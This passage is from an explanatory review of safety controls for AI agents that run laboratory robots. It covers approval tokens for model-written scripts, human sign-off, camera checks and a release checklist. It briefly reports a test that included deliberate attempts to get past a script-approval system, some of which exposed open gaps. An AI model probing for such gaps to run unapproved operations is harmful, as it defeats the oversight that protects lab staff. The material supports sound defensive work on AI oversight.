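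Before issuing a token, software screens the model's script for forbidden instructions, runs it in a simulator and compares every operation with the limits for the device involved. It blocks any script that exceeds a limit. If the script uses a device without recorded limits, or the simulator gives no clear result, a person has to decide whether to issue the token.

The software also stores the hash of each approved script, so an identical script can skip the simulation next time. These approvals do not expire. If an operator tightens a limit, an old script that breaks the new limit can still run until the operator cancels its approval by hand. In chemistry, if someone found a damaged seal and lowered a reactor's limit from 80 °C to 60 °C, a previously approved script that refluxes at 65 °C could still run. Including the hardware graph in the approval avoids this, but then every change to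 the graph requires new checks. Wang and colleagues considered blanket rechecking too burdensome during routine tuning, but another simulation adds little time to a synthesis that takes hours.

QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes a test of the system on 1,932 scripts, including deliberate attempts to get around it. The system rejected no legitimate calibration scripts, but some of the other scripts it approved exposed gaps that remain open.

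An approval system also fails if people can bypass it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Toronto in which an AI agent decided the order in which to analyse 28 small reactions on a real instrument. A researcher approved a limit of 20 injections, then decided about 20 minutes later to have every reaction measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The change did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But people will go around a system that can't handle ordinary changes, so amendments need their own quick approval route.

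### Which programs need a person's approval

Laboratories differ on which actions require human involvement. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) can read the state of devices freely but needs the user's approval for every operation that changes something. Wang and colleagues require a person mainly for actions that could cause irreversible damage or that the simulator can't cover. They did not connect the model to one especially hazardous device, an oven that supplies the atoms.

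In Toronto, the researcher approved the limits once, and the agent then worked within them. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples. Over the whole campaign, software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including three attempts to queue a sample that was already queued and two requests that clashed with another user of the instrument.

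Approving limits works well for measurements, where a bad choice mostly wastes time and sample. For a synthesis, it makes more sense to approve the whole program, because steps that are each within the limits can still be dangerous in combination. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not assess chemical hazards. Approving every pump movement would be no better than approving limits, because someone who clicks "approve" hundreds of times will stop reading.

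A reasonable rule, though it is an inference, would require a chemist to approve every program before its first run and again after any change to the program, the hardware graph or the scale. An unchanged program could then run a fixed number of times on the same approval. In the Duke and Maryland system, people already issue tokens that work this way, and operators can revoke them.

### What the reviewer needs to see

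A reviewer needs the record of every deliberate change from the source procedure, not just a report that the program passed all checks. ACRA's programs passed even with changes such as 3 extractions instead of 30.

The reviewer also needs the source procedure beside the program, the origin of every value that software filled in, any rules the checks could not test, and the calculations from the hazard review. If the laboratory has approved an earlier version, the software should highlight the changes from that version.

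A record of the previous run helps with a repeat run. According to Delley and colleagues, the VERID system produces a record that aligns each line of code with video of the robot and the history of each well. A reviewer can use it to see where the robot departed from the program.

The approval should also state what the person reviewed. For records that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires an electronic signature to include the signer's name, the date and time, and a meaning such as "review" or "approval". The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can easily transfer it to another record. Most research laboratories don't have to follow these rules, but stating the meaning is still useful to them, because a chemist who checked the translation may not have reviewed the hazards.

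### Confirming the physical setup

The checks so far assume that the equipment on the bench matches the software's description. On a liquid handler, a person usually loads the plates, tips and reagents, and a camera can check the setup.

*A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at UCLA to check the deck layout of the Opentrons Flex. An ordinary webcam beside the robot photographs the deck. Software divides the image into 14 regions, identifies the item in each and compares the layout with the one the protocol requires. It then marks items as correct, missing, misplaced or not part of the protocol. In laboratory use, the system returned a result in about four seconds.

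The group tested the system on these images:

| Test | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty deck | 113 | All free slots recognised as empty |
| Completed deck for a respiratory virus test | 29 | 389 of 406 slot results correct (95.8%) |
| Partly hidden reservoirs in 24 arrangements | 480 | All 6,720 regions located correctly |
| Three camera positions, each with two kinds of lighting | 154 | 2,107 of 2,156 items identified correctly (97.7%) |

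An operator would find the system less reliable than it looks from these percentages. On the completed deck, it mistook one aluminium block for a similar one in 15 of the 29 images, so more than half of the images of a correct deck produced at least one false warning. In the lighting test, the errors were concentrated in particular conditions. With one combination of camera position and lighting, the system misidentified the block in all 25 images, so taking another picture from the same place would not have helped.

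The tests give less evidence about how often the system misses mistakes. It detected when a plate had not yet been added, and the group shows an example where it found a tip rack in the wrong slot. But they did not deliberately introduce a range of setup mistakes and count how many it missed. The system also can't measure liquid volumes or detect a single missing tip. It can't stop the robot either, so the operator has to see the warning and act on it.

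Qiu and colleagues also describe DeckCheck, a commercial system from Tecan that compares a photograph of the deck with a stored one. According to its manual, it can't detect some differences, including a plate rotated by 180 degrees. Rotating a 96-well plate this way would reverse the whole layout, swapping well A1 with H12, without leaving any slot empty.

A camera cannot tell whether the expected bottle contains methanol or water. On a Chemputer, a person should therefore compare each bottle's label and concentration with the reagent list, follow its tube to the valve, and compare the installed modules with the hardware graph. This recommendation is an inference from the ways a graph can be wrong, and no study has measured how many mistakes these checks catch.

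### Rehearsing with water

Agilent's *Bravo Platform User Guide*, the manual for a commercial liquid handler, tells users to always rehearse a new protocol. They can do a dry run with empty containers or a mock run with water. Either can show that a stored position is wrong, and a mock run can also reveal leaks, blockages and inaccurate volumes.

For methyl benzoate, the operator could weigh the water delivered at each step. The sulfuric acid step should deliver about 1 g, but the balance will show almost nothing if the tube is full of air. Delivering the full 131 mL would also show whether the reactor on the bench is large enough.

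A rehearsal with water can't test everything. Water doesn't boil at 65 °C, so the rehearsal doesn't test whether the condenser can handle methanol vapour. If water also replaces the ethyl acetate, no layers form and the extraction goes untested. The rehearsal also produces no carbon dioxide. After the rehearsal, the operator has to remove the leftover water, which would ruin a water-sensitive reaction, and connect the real reagents. The operator therefore has to do the setup check after the rehearsal, or repeat it then.

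A rehearsal may also leave out parts of the program. Opentrons' *Use Case*, a documentation page on dry runs, shows how to add a setting that skips long delays and the actions of attached modules such as heaters. This saves time but leaves those steps untested. If someone leaves the setting on for the real experiment, the robot will skip the heating even though the program file is unchanged, so the approval record should include the run settings.

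### Starting at small scale

A small first run tests the chemistry with less material at risk. It can show that a published reaction doesn't work, as happened with ACRA's sugar derivative, or that the mixture foams or forms a solid that blocks a tube.

The smaller run has to suit the hardware. At a tenth of the scale, the methyl benzoate mixture would be about 5 mL, far too little for a 250 mL reactor, and the 0.1 mL of acid could easily be lost in the tubing. Half scale in a 100 mL reactor is more practical, since the volume would rise from about 25 mL during the reaction to 66 mL in the first extraction. Changing the amounts and the reactor changes both the program and the graph, so both need checking and approval.

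A successful small run does not prove that a larger one is safe, as the T2 Laboratories explosion showed. Each increase in scale needs its own heat calculation and approval.

### Faults that appear only during a run

Some faults occur only while the robot is running. A pipette can draw in air, a tip can fall off or a filter can clog. In the Toronto campaign, two of the 28 reactions gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed sample transfers.

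Expensive liquid handlers from Hamilton and Tecan monitor the pressure in the pipette to detect such faults, but the OT-2 doesn't. AEGIS, whose rule checker examines programs before a run, uses a webcam instead. Its software takes four images as the tip draws, carries and releases liquid, and compares them with a statistical model of normal transfers. Setty and colleagues tested this model on recorded images from plates it had not been trained on. It caught 23 of 36 planted failures, including 5 of 6 cases where no liquid was released but only 1 of 6 air bubbles. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells.

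On a 96-well plate with four failed transfers, those rates would mean two or three caught failures and about 55 false alarms. To avoid so many interruptions, the live system sends suspicious wells to a language model that can interpret images, and only that model can pause the robot. In a slower and more expensive mode, the language model examines every well after the first six, which are used for calibration. The group planted one failure in each live run and did five runs per condition:

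| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught in default mode | Caught when the model examined every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | – |

The result for water matters because methanol, sulfuric acid and ethyl acetate are also colourless. Weighing the plate or measuring the dispensed liquid from above would be a better check for these liquids.

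The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failure. Capturing the images and waiting for the language model took about 9.5 seconds, and the robot then continued to the next point where it could pause. If a program uses the same tip for several wells, the next well may be contaminated before the robot stops.

### Correcting errors on the Chemputer

A robot can sometimes adjust to a problem instead of stopping. In *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* (2024), Leonov, Hammer and colleagues added sensors for temperature, colour, pH and other conditions to the Chemputer. They also created dynamic XDL steps, in which sensor readings determine what the robot does next.

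The clearest demonstration was the slow addition of hydrogen peroxide to a sulfur compound, a reaction that releases a lot of heat. The program paused the addition whenever the mixture became too warm. The robot completed this step on a 25 g scale without exceeding the procedure's 75 °C limit.

The robot then heated the mixture to 85 °C, as the published procedure specified, and the sensor recorded an uncontrolled release of heat. The program did not respond, because at that stage it only recorded the temperature. The correction worked only in the step for which someone had written a rule. A discrepancy check would have accepted the heating step because it matched the published text.

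In another synthesis, a colour sensor detected when the iodine had been used up, so the robot could adjust the reaction time. The rate of colour change worked better than fixed colour thresholds, which were unreliable because the room's lighting changed. Leonov and colleagues write that without such a sensor, a chemist has to find the reaction time in a supervised trial run. They also used a camera to detect syringe breakage, the Chemputer's most common critical failure, and alert the operator.

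*Standardization and Control of Grignard Reactions in a Universal Chemical Synthesis Machine* describes an earlier use of NMR measurements for feedback control during a strongly exothermic reaction.

More general error correction is still mostly a proposal. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* added conditions to XDL, so that a robot can, for example, stop a reaction only if a measurement calls for it. In the demonstration, simple computations were carried out by moving coloured liquids between vials. The paper also suggests a "watchdog" that would pause a synthesis, restart a faulty heater and call the operator if the restart failed. The theory in *Chemputer and chemputation* requires error detection and correction at every step. Some errors, such as adding acid to the wrong flask, can't be corrected this way because the robot can't take the acid back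 out.

Programs that react to sensors are also harder to check before a run. One yes-or-no condition creates two possible paths, and ten independent conditions create 1,024. Wang and colleagues' simulator follows only one path, so they don't rely on it to approve scripts whose operations depend on measurements. For a Chemputer program with a temperature rule, the simulation should at least include readings above and below the threshold, and a sensor failure.

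### A release checklist

This checklist for the first run of the methyl benzoate program combines documented practices with inferences from the failures described so far:

| Item | Evidence | Do not start, or stop, if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Fingerprints of the program and hardware graph, plus run settings | Anything differs from the approved record |
| Automatic checks | Reports for this version | A check failed, or nobody has resolved an untested rule |
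| Changes from the source | List with original wording and reasons | The program contains an unlisted change |
| Hazards | Heat and gas calculations, signed by a qualified reviewer | A necessary value is missing, or the vent is closed |
| Approval | Name, time and meaning of the signature | It is missing, or a limit has changed since |
| Rehearsal | Log and weights from the water run | There was a leak, or a volume was outside the agreed tolerance |
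| Equipment | Installed modules compared with the graph after the rehearsal | The reactor is smaller than the graph states |
| Reagents | Labels, concentrations and volumes at each position | A label is missing or a bottle holds too little |
| Sensors and emergency stop | Test readings and a test stop before adding reagents | A sensor gives no reading, or the pumps keep running |
| Small-scale run | Temperature record and product analysis | The mixture heated unexpectedly, or no product formed |
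| Start of the full run | A chemist watching the first additions and the heating | Temperature, pressure or liquid levels leave the expected range |

The emergency stop needs its own test because a laboratory may never have used it. Liu and colleagues had an emergency stop in Toronto but did not try it during their campaign. The test should also show what keeps running after the stop. An emergency stop during the bicarbonate addition should stop the pumps but leave the stirrer running and the vent open, so that the bicarbonate already in the reactor can finish reacting.
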